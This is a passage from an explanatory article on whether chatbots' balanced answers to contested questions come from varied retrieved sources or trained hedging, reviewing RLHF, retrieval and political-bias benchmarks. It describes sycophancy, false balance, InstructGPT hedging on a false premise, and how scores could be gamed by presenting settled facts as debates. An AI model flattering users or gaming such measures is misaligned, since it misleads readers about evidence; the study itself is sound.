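# Whether balanced chatbot answers come from varied sources or from trained hedging

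## How a chatbot answer comes to sound balanced

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are neural networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. When people ask them about issues on which the public disagrees, the answers often sound evenhanded. That tone may come from disagreement among the documents the chatbot retrieved, or from a habit, learned in training, of speaking evenhandedly about anything that looks controversial, whatever the documents contain.

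*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) gives a one-sentence case for each side of the question of whether university should be free. The case for is that free tuition could reduce student debt, help the economy and open education to everyone. The case against is that it isn't really free, because it costs taxpayers billions and some of the money goes on students who never finish. A chatbot will usually present both, add that there are good arguments on each side, and conclude that the right policy depends on a country's budget and priorities. The system could produce this same reasonable answer after retrieving twenty documents or without retrieving any.

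Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*. They asked ChatGPT what small business owners think about current tax policy. The answer described mixed views: owners liked the prospect of permanent tax rules, but many felt that earlier cuts had mostly helped large corporations. They point out that a user who can't inspect the retrieval can't tell whether this answer reflects varied sources or a learned style.

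The *stance* of a text is the side it takes on a question, on a scale from -1 (against) through 0 (neutral) to +1 (for). *Hedging* is wording that weakens or qualifies a claim, such as "may", "some argue" or "it depends". A *balanced tone* is wording that sounds impartial, regardless of the evidence for what it says.

An answer can have a stance of 0 because it sets out both cases in full or because it commits to nothing. *The Chameleon Nature of LLMs* (2025) labels a response "balanced" if it acknowledges both supportive and critical evidence, while its "unclear" label includes responses that take no clear position. *Coverage* measures the same difference on a scale, as the share of the distinct, substantive arguments on a question that an answer states specifically.

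### What training contributes

In *pretraining*, developers train a network on trillions of words and word fragments (tokens), adjusting its numerical weights until it predicts the next token well. Most developers don't publish the text they use, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists about 5.9 trillion tokens from 3.9 billion documents. Web pages make up 76% of the tokens and academic documents 14%. Most of the rest is code and mathematics, and encyclopedic text makes up 0.04%.

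A collection of that size almost certainly contains many pages arguing for free tuition and many arguing against it. The model can therefore reproduce both cases, as it can for any familiar debate, without retrieving any documents. It does this from its *parametric knowledge*, which is what it can produce from training alone.

The proportions of different arguments in the training text depend partly on engineering choices, so they needn't match public opinion or the weight of the evidence. For example, Ettinger and colleagues sort web pages by topic and by an automatic quality score, then drop low scorers and repeat some of the best up to seven times. Their scoring program learned what good text looks like from question-and-answer collections and chatbot conversations, so it presumably gives patient explanations higher scores than rants.

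A pretrained model continues text and is not yet a chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows one completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006 with the right name, then continuing with loosely related scraps of web text. Given the tuition question, such a model might produce a fiery op-ed for one side, and on a second try, one for the other. Any balance is spread across many outputs, so a later step has to put both sides into a single answer.

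*Instruction tuning* is the first possible source of the balanced tone. Developers continue the same next-token training on requests paired with example answers. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe, used 2.1 million examples. About 300,000 came from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT, so a model trained on them can learn ChatGPT's manner. If the example answers to political questions list two sides without choosing one, the model learns to answer that way and can do the same on questions that none of the examples covered.

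*Preference training* uses comparisons between answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard version, used to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Paid labelers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. The researchers then trained a second network, the *reward model*, to predict those rankings. It gives each answer a score, and the gap between two scores determines the predicted odds that a labeler would prefer the higher-scoring answer. If a hedged answer scores one point above a blunt one, the model predicts that labelers would prefer the hedged answer about 73% of the time.

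In the last step, the chatbot generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from becoming too different from its starting version. The whole procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that gets a similar result without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Training makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. It changes the model most on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. *Alignment Pretraining* used 150,000 such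 pairs.

Both methods base the reward on the text of the answer. A rater who compares two replies about tuition can see which is more measured, but often can't see whether either one drew on any evidence. If raters prefer a measured tone, training makes that tone more common. Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to reward "epistemic humility", and they suspect that this trained the reward model to give hedged answers higher scores. Their model, InstructGPT, was asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, and its answer began by stating that the outcome was impossible to predict accurately.

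Ouyang and colleagues give another example, in which InstructGPT was asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. It replied that there was no clear answer, credited one theory to "some experts" and a different one to others, and noted the lack of hard scientific evidence. Ouyang and colleagues correctly present this as a failure to notice a false premise. The reply also shows that an answer can sound like a fair summary of a debate when no debate exists.

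Lambert describes preference tuning as "largely about *style*", but rejects the idea that everything developers do after pretraining is superficial. Rafailov and colleagues write that developers may want a model to be aware of a misconception that half the population holds, but certainly don't want it to assert the misconception half the time. A model learns about such misconceptions in pretraining, and later training determines how its answers treat them.

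The selection can also go wrong if a model habitually gives two sides, because it would then present that misconception and its correction as equals. This is *false balance*, which means treating two positions as comparably supported when the evidence strongly favours one.

Preference training can also encourage *sycophancy*, the shaping of an answer to please the user or match the user's apparent views. Sycophancy can produce balanced answers as well as the flattery and one-sided agreement people usually associate with it, because a user who sounds undecided may be most pleased by an answer that sounds undecided too. The sign of sycophancy is *user responsiveness*, meaning how far an answer's stance moves when only the user's stated view changes.

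### What happens when the question arrives

The model's weights are normally fixed by the time anyone asks about tuition, but the text in its input still varies, and some of that text comes from the developer. A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the developer places ahead of the conversation. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports that the system prompt on the company's own website tells Claude to try to represent multiple perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. To follow that instruction, Claude has to judge which questions lack consensus, and without documents in its input it has to rely on parametric knowledge.

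A developer can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon without retraining the model, and a business that builds its own product on the same model can supply different instructions. The same model may therefore sound impartial on one site and partisan on another. A developer's preference for neutrality can also shape answers in other ways. Developers write neutrality into longer published norms, such as OpenAI (2025), and Anthropic rewards evenhanded traits during training.

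*Retrieval* means fetching documents, usually by web search, and placing them in the model's input before it answers. It is the only stage that brings in evidence from outside the model. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, groups it with methods that add to a model's input without changing its weights. For the tuition question, the process works roughly as follows.

1. The model, or software around it, writes one or more search queries. "Benefits of free university" and "should university be free" will bring back different pages.
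2. A search engine returns a ranked list of results. The ranking mostly reflects how well a page matches the query and how prominent it is.
3. Software selects passages, since whole pages are often too long to use. Agrawal and colleagues, for example, cut documents into overlapping chunks of 4,000 tokens and kept the 10 to 60 best matches.
4. The model composes an answer from everything now in its input: the system prompt, the question and the passages.
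5. The system attaches citations. Some models write them along with the text, and other systems match sentences to documents afterwards.

The first three steps determine the *source balance*, which is the mix of stances among the documents the system had when it wrote. A tilt can enter at any of these steps, sometimes where it isn't obvious. Agrawal and colleagues point out that two texts on opposite sides of an issue tend to share a vocabulary, so software that compares wording rates them as similar. A filter meant to remove near-duplicates may then remove a dissenting document and keep two that agree but are worded differently.

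A citation doesn't prove that a claim came from the cited page. A model could write a sentence about student debt from parametric knowledge, and the system could then find a page that agrees and link it. *Citation faithfulness* requires that the cited document shaped the claim, not just that it agrees with it. Users see the finished answer and its links, but not most of the steps that produced them.

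### Why the cause matters to a reader

A balanced answer is evidence that researchers are split only if the chatbot gives such answers more often when they are split than when they agree. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that researchers are split on some question and a 50% chance that they largely agree. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that a chatbot gives a balanced answer 90% of the time when researchers are split and 20% of the time when they agree. After a balanced answer, the probability of a real split rises to about 82%. If a second chatbot gives balanced answers 90% of the time in both situations, the probability stays at 50%. The second chatbot may well be right that researchers are split on a question such as tuition, but it would have been just as likely to give a balanced answer if they agreed.

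Even the first chatbot describes the debate as it appears in its search results, which may differ from the debate among people who have studied the question. But a reader can in principle check those results.

*Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) contrasts conventional results pages, which spread disagreement over about ten separate results, with generative search engines, which return one coherent text. Someone looking at ten links can notice that eight of them lean the same way, but someone reading a single composed answer can't see this unless the answer mentions it. This matters more as language models with web search begin to replace traditional search engines, a shift that Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) take as their starting point in *MILLSTONE*.

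The two causes can also act together, and probably often do. If eight of ten retrieved passages favour free tuition and two oppose it, and the answer gives each side a paragraph of equal length, the arguments may well come from the documents, but the equal weighting does not. A trained habit of evenhandedness might also lead a model to search for "arguments for and against free university", in which case the sources really are varied and the habit is the reason they are.

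Agrawal and colleagues argue that careful writing can't make up for one-sided retrieval, because a model can only reason over what it receives. That seems right for a question about what sellers on a particular forum thought last month. It's too strong for a question about free tuition, where the model's weights already contain the missing arguments and it can add them unprompted. Since both the retrieved documents and the model's training can make an answer balanced, we need to estimate how much each contributes. The natural measure of the documents' share is *evidence responsiveness*, which is how far an answer's stance moves when the stance of the supplied documents changes and everything else stays fixed.

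## What each explanation predicts

Training can make an answer balanced in more than one way, so a test has to distinguish four explanations rather than two. The example is again the answer that gives both sides on free tuition and chooses neither.

- The *source explanation* is that the retrieved documents disagreed and the answer follows them.
- The *tone explanation* is that the model has a trained habit of sounding impartial.
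- The *knowledge explanation* is that the training text contained many arguments on each side, and the answer reproduces them from parametric knowledge.
- The *approval explanation* is that nothing in the input shows which side the user is on, and a two-sided answer is the safest way to please.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, provide figures that show how pleasing an unknown user could lead to balance. They asked 7,434 people in the United States for their positions on contested issues, had them rate AI answers, and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Answers that argued the liberal side averaged 0.75 among people on that side and 0.47 among their opponents. Answers with one paragraph for each side averaged 0.69 and 0.68. If p is the probability that the user is on the liberal side, the one-sided answer has the higher expected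 approval only when

0.75p + 0.47(1 − p) > 0.69p + 0.68(1 − p),

which requires p to be above about 0.78. The figures for conservative answers give the same threshold. A system that simply maximised approval would therefore present both sides until the user's own side was fairly clear, and then drop the other one.

A fixed habit counts as tone, even if the model learned it from raters who liked measured answers. The approval explanation applies only if the answer adjusts to the person asking.

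A developer's instructions can also produce a balanced tone. Stanford's business school reports that when Andrew Hall and coauthors prompted models to take a neutral stance, the answers were more likely to contain words such as "complex" and "sides", and users were more likely to trust them. Anyone testing the four explanations should keep the system prompt fixed, or an effect of the instructions will look like an effect of training.

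### Why an ordinary answer can't decide between them

Suppose a user asks whether university should be free, without expressing a view, and the search returns five pages in favour and five against. The source explanation predicts a balanced answer because the pages are split. The tone explanation predicts one because the question sounds controversial, the knowledge explanation because the training text contains arguments on both sides, and the approval explanation because the user hasn't taken a side.

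A balanced answer is about equally likely under all four explanations, so it doesn't favour any of them. Asking more questions of the same kind doesn't help, because all four predict balanced answers to those too. To distinguish the explanations, a tester has to change one input while keeping the others fixed, or choose questions for which the explanations predict different answers.

### Three quantities to measure

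To measure evidence responsiveness, the tester asks the same question twice, once with documents that all support a position and once with documents that all oppose it, and scores the stance of each answer:

evidence responsiveness = (stance with all-supporting documents − stance with all-opposing documents) / 2.

The result is 1 if the answer shifts from fully in favor to fully opposed, and 0 if it doesn't shift. A negative value means the answer moved away from the documents' position.

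Tests should include documents that lean in each direction. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Factual Yet One-Sided* that when a model's own tendency matches the retrieved material, the stance of the answer may reflect both. In the simple case, the model has a constant lean b, and the documents add or subtract an amount e. The two stances are then b + e and b − e, so half their difference is e and their average is b. This method works less well near the ends of the scale, where an answer already at +0.9 has almost no room to move, so a tester should report both stances as well as the calculated values.

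Yang and colleagues leave refusals out of the stance score and count them separately, because scoring them as 0 would make a system look more neutral whenever it refused to answer. Their score is an average over many questions, so a system that argued for one side on half the questions and for the other side on the rest would score 0 without giving a single balanced answer. A tester who wants to explain balanced answers therefore has to look at the answers one by one.

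User responsiveness has the same form, with the documents fixed:

user responsiveness = (stance when the user supports the position − stance when the user opposes it) / 2.

The last measurement compares the *hedging rate*, the share of answers that hedge, between runs where all the supplied documents agree and runs where they disagree. The runs with one-sided documents already provide the first rate, so a tester only needs to add runs with mixed documents.

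This comparison depends on what counts as disagreement. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had experts classify the search results for 458 queries. When the results agreed, the researchers expected a direct answer with no added uncertainty. When opinions or research findings conflicted, they expected a neutral summary of the debate. They put results that differ but are compatible in a separate class. For example, one page may report that buses are faster than cars in some cities, and another that driving is usually faster. Both can be true, so a good answer combines them and doesn't present them as a debate. A tester who counted those pages as disagreeing would misread the accurate answer "It depends on the city."

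*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes that words such as "probably" often don't match a model's internal confidence, so hedging isn't a reliable guide to what a model is unsure of. A scorer should also distinguish hedging from giving in to the user. The scoring guide in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) does this by giving no hedging points to a reply like "you're completely right" that doesn't qualify its own claims.

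The table gives the predictions for each explanation acting alone.

| Explanation | Evidence responsiveness | User responsiveness | Hedging rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | High | Near 0 | Low when documents agree, high when they disagree | Follows the arguments in the documents |
| Tone | Near 0 | Near 0 | High in both cases | Can be low, since the tone needs no specific arguments |
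| Knowledge | Near 0 | Near 0 | Similar in both cases, and high only if the training text is divided | High on familiar questions, including arguments missing from the documents |
| Approval | Near 0 | High | Similar in both cases, but lower once the user takes a side | Both sides for a silent user, mostly one side for a user with a stated view |

Real systems will probably score between the values in the table's rows. An evidence responsiveness of 0.4, for instance, would suggest that the documents affect the answer but that something else limits their effect.

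High evidence responsiveness shows only that documents can change an answer. To conclude that they made a particular answer balanced, we'd also need to know that the documents used for that answer contained mixed views.

### Why knowledge is hard to separate from tone

The tone and knowledge rows are nearly the same because both causes are in the model's weights, and neither makes the answer depend on the documents or the user.

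An experiment on Llama 2, an older model from Meta, suggests that varied sources and trained hedging normally work together. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) asked the pretrained model and its chat version 434 controversial yes-or-no questions, sampling five answers per question from each model. GPT-4 sorted the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The pretrained model mostly gave one side, while the chat version mostly gave both and was more consistent across the five samples.

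Lake and colleagues then tried to get the pretrained model to produce answers like the chat version's without further training. They put example answers in its input, along with hints about what the new answer should contain. The results resembled the chat version's answers about as closely as those answers resembled each other. The hints supplied some of the content, so we can't tell from this what the pretrained model would have produced unaided. Still, it's most likely that pretraining supplied the arguments and later training put them into one answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls this *Overton pluralism*, meaning one answer covers the whole range of reasonable views, and suggests that RLHF may steer models towards it if users prefer it.

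The balance in an answer about tuition might depend on both knowledge and tone, so it may make little sense to ask which one produced it. It is more useful to test whether the model gives two sides selectively. The knowledge explanation predicts that the model will stop giving two sides when its training text is one-sided, while the tone explanation predicts that it will continue. InstructGPT's answer about eating socks after meditating had the balanced tone even though there is no literature on the subject.

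Suitable questions are hard to find. One of the 434 questions asks whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. Scientists agree that there weren't, but many web pages argue that there were, so a two-sided answer could still come from parametric knowledge. To separate the two explanations, a test needs a question on which nearly all the *text* takes one side, or an invented dispute that nobody has written about.

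Some direct evidence suggests that models take stances from their training text. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from the training data of three open models and classified their stances on eight policy issues. These stances had a correlation of 0.88 with the models' responses to 239 policy statements. The relationship was already present in most of the models before any post-training.

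That is a strong correlation, but it covers only eight issues and doesn't establish a cause. The models were also agreeing or disagreeing with statements, so a score near 0 meant that they alternated between the two, not that they presented both sides in one answer. The three pretraining collections had very similar stances, even though Ceron and colleagues chose them because they didn't overlap. Models from different developers may therefore differ little in parametric knowledge.

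Ceron and colleagues also found that left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, by at least 1.66 to 1. If models reproduced the proportions in their training text, many answers would lean to one side. Equal space for both sides is therefore weak evidence that a model learned this format after pretraining, even when every argument comes from pretraining.

### The view that models relay expert consensus

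In *Consensus machines* (Skeptical Science, 2025), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather gives a more favourable account of where chatbot answers come from. He argues that pretraining makes common, consistent answers likely, that later training favours one good answer over many plausible ones, and that retrieval adds current evidence, so the result is usually a mainstream answer. He notes that even Grok, whose developer xAI has tried to change its political slant, is surprisingly accurate on climate change, vaccines and evolution.

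Matthews similarly argues in *Pro-social media* that models converge because their developers train them on very similar text. In Matthews's example, Grok's replies about a video of a fatal shooting contradicted the account that many conservatives in the discussion favoured. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) quotes John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times*, who groups chatbots with radio and television as media that favour the views of experts and elites.

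This view adds to the knowledge explanation the claim that the knowledge follows expert opinion. If that's right, chatbots will give one-sided answers where experts agree and balanced ones where they don't, and a balanced answer will be evidence that experts are split. The examples count against the strongest form of the tone explanation, that models hedge on everything people argue about. Such a model would hedge on whether the climate is warming, but Hausfather reports that you have to try quite hard to get current models to cast doubt on it. Grok's unwelcome replies also count against the approval explanation, although Matthews is less sure here and names sycophancy as the main reason for doubt.

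The consensus view is weakest in assuming that common text matches expert opinion. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) argue that scientists reject fringe work using judgement that models lack, acquired over years among other experts. Collins and colleagues think models usually give the mainstream answer anyway, because mainstream science dominates online text on technical subjects. The consensus view should therefore hold for the age of the Earth and be less reliable for, say, a diet that enthusiasts write about far more than researchers do. The evidence for it also comes mostly from settled questions, where answers are one-sided, so it does less to explain why an answer on tuition is balanced.

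### What balance ought to be

Why an answer is balanced doesn't determine whether it should be. A trained habit of hedging can produce the right answer on tuition by luck, and a system that follows its sources closely will produce false balance if a search on a settled question returns five pages on each side.

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) introduced *maximum equal approval*, the most developed proposal for what a neutral answer should look like. Under this standard, as many people as possible on each side should find that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side should approve.

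Stray and colleagues later gave this a mathematical form. For two groups with approval scores s₁ and s₂, they first keep only the answers on the *Pareto frontier*, where no other answer would raise one group's approval without lowering the other's. From these they choose the answer with the smallest gap |s₁ − s₂|. Without the first step, they could choose an answer that both groups dislike equally, since its gap would be zero. On each of their 20 issues, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. On 60% of the issues, the two-paragraph answer was the best of those tested.

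These scores don't show what caused the balance, because the researchers had instructed GPT-5.4 to write one paragraph for each side, and the participants rated the text.

Stray considered and rejected a simpler standard, that an AI system shouldn't change anyone's political views. A system trained to that standard would have to hide good evidence whenever it might change someone's mind. Stray writes that if one side has better arguments, those arguments should persuade people.

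The main alternative to maximum equal approval is to weight by evidence, giving each position the space and confidence that the evidence supports. On tuition, the two standards may recommend similar answers, because evidence about costs and graduation rates can't determine how much taxpayers owe to students. They differ on settled facts. Stray and colleagues would include a position when enough people hold it, which they describe as representing people rather than ideas. Suppose a plain statement that the climate is warming scores 0.9 with people who accept it and 0.2 with people who don't, while a vaguer answer scores 0.6 with both (these numbers are invented). If no other answer does better, maximum equal approval selects the vague answer, while weighting by evidence selects the plain one regardless of how many people object.

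Stray and colleagues accept that approval isn't the same as truth. They cover only questions of value, such as whether to favour carbon taxes, and leave out factual ones, such as whether climate change is happening. They argue that most real controversies involve values, and that people will mark down misleading arguments from the other side, which should push answers towards the facts. The second claim is plausible when both sides can recognise a misleading argument, but less so when one side sincerely believes the false claim. They leave testing it to future work. Stray's earlier research proposal, *Politically Neutral AI* (2025), lists telling the truth as a separate goal and plans separate tests for factual questions with a high degree of consensus.

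Weighting by evidence is difficult because somebody, usually the chatbot's developer, has to decide what is settled. Approval, by contrast, can be checked by outsiders with a survey. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that developers can only approximate true neutrality. A reasonable approximation would weight factual claims by evidence and use equal approval for the remaining disagreements about values. People will still dispute which disagreements are about facts and which are about values. One participant in the 2026 study, after reading a two-sided answer on school vouchers, objected that there was no other side to consider.

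## Measuring balance in the wording of an answer

Most published scores for balance are based only on the text of the answers. Researchers collect thousands of answers and have a second model, an *automated grader*, score them against written criteria. This is the easiest way to measure balance because researchers don't need access to the documents or the training behind the answers. But they can learn something about the cause of the balance from these scores only by comparing conditions that differ in one known respect, such as the instructions.

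### Anthropic's Paired Prompts test

In November 2025 Anthropic released a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics. The two requests in a pair concern the same topic but come from opposing political sides. One pair, for example, deals with Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The nine types of task include persuasive essays, funny stories and evaluations of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the answers on three measures:

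- *Even-handedness* is whether both answers in a pair are helpful, with similar depth and strength of evidence. A pair with three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score.
- *Opposing perspectives* is how far an answer acknowledges the other side's views.
- *Refusals* are answers that decline the request.

Even-handedness compares two answers, so it doesn't measure the balance within either of them. A model that wrote an equally good and equally one-sided essay for each party could get full marks.

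The measure of opposing perspectives is closer to a measure of balanced tone. Anthropic's documentation for the test describes a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 means a clear, confident argument and 5 means so much hedging that a reader can hardly find a position. The grader looks for hedging language, which includes opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty and caveats. An answer can get a high score either by explaining the other side's best argument or by adding "experts disagree" to every paragraph.

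In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on newer models. The table gives Anthropic's figures for 2025 and the paper's figures for 2026. The opposing-perspectives figures are the share of answers that acknowledged opposing views.

| Model | Year | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 96% | 34% | Near 0 |
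| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2025 | 66% | 31% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 91% | 37% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 90% | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2026 | 90% | 42% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 82% | 27% | 7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 2026 | 53% | 30% | 10% |

Grok 4 and Llama 4 acknowledged opposing views about equally often, but their even-handedness scores are 30 points apart, so the two measures capture different things.

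Scores are hard to compare across models because the test conditions differed. Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their developers' system prompts, but GPT-5 (89% on even-handedness) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) without one. Phan and colleagues used a different grader from Anthropic's, so the fall from Grok 4 to Grok 4.3 may partly reflect the set-up. Anthropic also corrected one of its figures eleven days after publication, raising Sonnet 4.5's score for opposing perspectives from 28% to 35%.

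The choice of grader seems to matter little on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on the even-handedness of 92% of pairs, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. The two models disagreed most over Llama 4. In an appendix on a check of 250 prompts, Anthropic reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only said that the issue was complex and that people disagreed about it, while Claude marked such pairs down. Both graders had the same written criteria, which didn't settle whether a neutral tone was enough when an answer had little content.

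More recent Claude models score close to the maximum on even-handedness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The improvement in even-handedness came from requests for funny stories with a political message and requests to persuade the user, so it is little evidence of how the model answers a neutral question about tuition.

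The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, reports in *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) that Anthropic gave three of its 5.5 models a still higher score, 99%, in October 2026. The site found neither the number of prompt pairs nor the name of the grader for that run. With scores this high, the test can hardly distinguish one recent Claude model from another.

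### OpenAI's political-bias evaluation

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that scores answers one at a time. Its roughly 500 questions cover 100 topics in five wordings each, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The neutral question on immigration asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged conservative question calls immigration an invasion and asks why the country doesn't use the military.

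GPT-5 grades each answer for bias from 0 to 1, where lower is better. It looks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without a valid reason. The worst-case scores were 0.138 for OpenAI's older model o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. The reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity also scored above zero.

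OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations aren't about politics, so that figure doesn't measure how often political answers are slanted.

OpenAI left web search out of the evaluation because search involves separate systems for finding and selecting sources. A good score therefore can't be due to varied search results. The evaluation also doesn't test whether the same model would remain balanced after a one-sided search.

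An answer breaks the rule about opinions if it says "the policy is wasteful", but not if it says "critics call the policy wasteful", even if the model has never read anything by a critic. Training a model to do well on this measure could therefore produce answers that sound sourced without being based on sources.

### Changing the tone with an instruction

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had people judge the answers instead of a grader. In their study, which Stanford GSB described in 2025, 10,007 Americans made 180,126 assessments by comparing pairs of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Participants saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and even many Democrats agreed. One widely used model appeared to lean left on 24 of the 30 topics.

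When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, the answers became more ambivalent and people perceived less slant in them. Republicans also became slightly more interested in using the models. The instruction supplied no new evidence, so an answer can seem more balanced without any change in its sources. Perceived slant therefore can't serve as a measure of source balance, though this result doesn't prove that ordinary balanced answers arise the same way.

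An instruction can also make answers less useful. Phan and colleagues tested this with 50 pairs of political subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, and 1,000 paired requests to praise or criticise them. They scored *sentiment consistency* (how similar the rhetoric was for both subjects) and *helpfulness consistency* (how directly and substantively the model answered).

Adding Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness to Claude Opus 4.7's input raised sentiment consistency from 39.3% to 50.8% but lowered helpfulness consistency from 64.3% to 52.4%. The model treated the two sides more similarly, but many of its answers went from fully to partly helpful. We would expect this if the instructions mostly added caution. The test overstates the loss of helpfulness for a reader who wants both sides, because its requests were for one side and the grader counted unrequested caveats against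 the answer.

### Measuring the arguments instead of the tone

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) measure content and tone separately in *DEBATEQA*. They collected 2,941 debatable questions, such as whether birth order influences personality. For each question, GPT-4 drafted several reference answers, each from a single point of view, using web pages on domains that the researchers considered trustworthy. Three people checked the answers. For the birth order question, one answer is that it has no lasting effect on broad personality traits, and another is that firstborns score higher on intelligence.

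The measure of content, *Perspective Diversity*, is a relative of coverage. A small language model receives the chatbot's answer with the request "Please restate." The researchers then calculate how well the small model predicts each reference answer, using a quantity called *perplexity*. For a reference answer with N tokens y₁ to y_N, and an input X that contains the chatbot's answer, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(yᵢ | X, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)).

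A perplexity of 4 means that the small model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose between four equally likely tokens. If the chatbot's answer already makes the same argument as a reference answer, that argument is easier to predict and the perplexity falls. Xu and colleagues combine the results for all the reference answers to a question into one score, where lower is better. Their scores matched human rankings well, with a correlation of 0.825.

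The other measure, *Dispute Awareness*, is 1 if an answer indicates that the question is debatable and 0 if it doesn't.

The two measures can give very different results because even a very weak model can usually identify a question as debatable, but can't necessarily explain the debate. Qwen2 0.5B, the smallest of the 12 models tested, indicated a dispute in 79% of its answers, which averaged only 72 tokens, but had the worst score for Perspective Diversity (6.56). GPT-4o indicated a dispute in 95% of its answers and had the best score for content (3.07).

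Perspective Diversity scores are harder to interpret when answers differ in length. The five models with the longest answers also had the five best scores. This is partly expected, since stating more arguments takes more words, but a tester should compare answers of similar length. Xu and colleagues warn that developers could raise Dispute Awareness scores by presenting settled facts as open debates, which would be false balance.

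A model can give wide coverage without using varied sources. When Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for comprehensive answers without giving it any documents, its score improved from 3.91 to 2.13 (lower is better). In a separate comparison using the ordinary prompt, adding ten search results improved its score only from 4.02 to 3.94. For Llama 3 8B, search results made the score worse, from 3.55 to 4.01. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may make better use of documents. But GPT-4o mini had evidently learned many of the arguments in training and didn't include them until it was asked for a comprehensive answer.

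### Why forced-choice tests rule balance out

Many tests of political bias present a statement and accept only "agree" or "disagree", or present two policies and accept only "A" or "B". Neither format allows a two-sided answer, so a model with no preference still has to choose, and its answers will look like either a consistent lean or alternation between the sides.

A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* asks whether a score in the exact middle comes from diverse perspectives that average out or from consistent centrism.

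GPT-5.5's results depend heavily on the test format. It scored 90% for even-handedness on the Paired Prompts test, but was close to a simulated Joe Biden when Phan and colleagues had models choose between US policy proposals by answering only "A" or "B". On the axis they used for both models and simulated politicians, GPT-5.5 was at -8.0, Biden at -9.4, Bernie Sanders at -11.4 and Donald Trump at +9.7.

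Both results can be right, because a model may favour one party's policies when it has to choose and still help both sides equally when asked. Forced choices can therefore reveal a lean that doesn't show in balanced wording. But we can't tell from either result whether GPT-5.5 presents one side or two when someone simply asks about tuition. Testing that requires open-ended questions, which OpenAI also prefers because, it says, multiple-choice tests cover only a narrow part of everyday use.

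### Open-ended writing on Swedish politics

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested six models on open-ended writing tasks before Sweden's September 2026 election. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 tasks, such as writing speeches and policy briefs. Each combination had three versions, which presented the proposal without judgment, as a good idea or as a bad idea. The models produced 148,302 texts, which Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted by stance.

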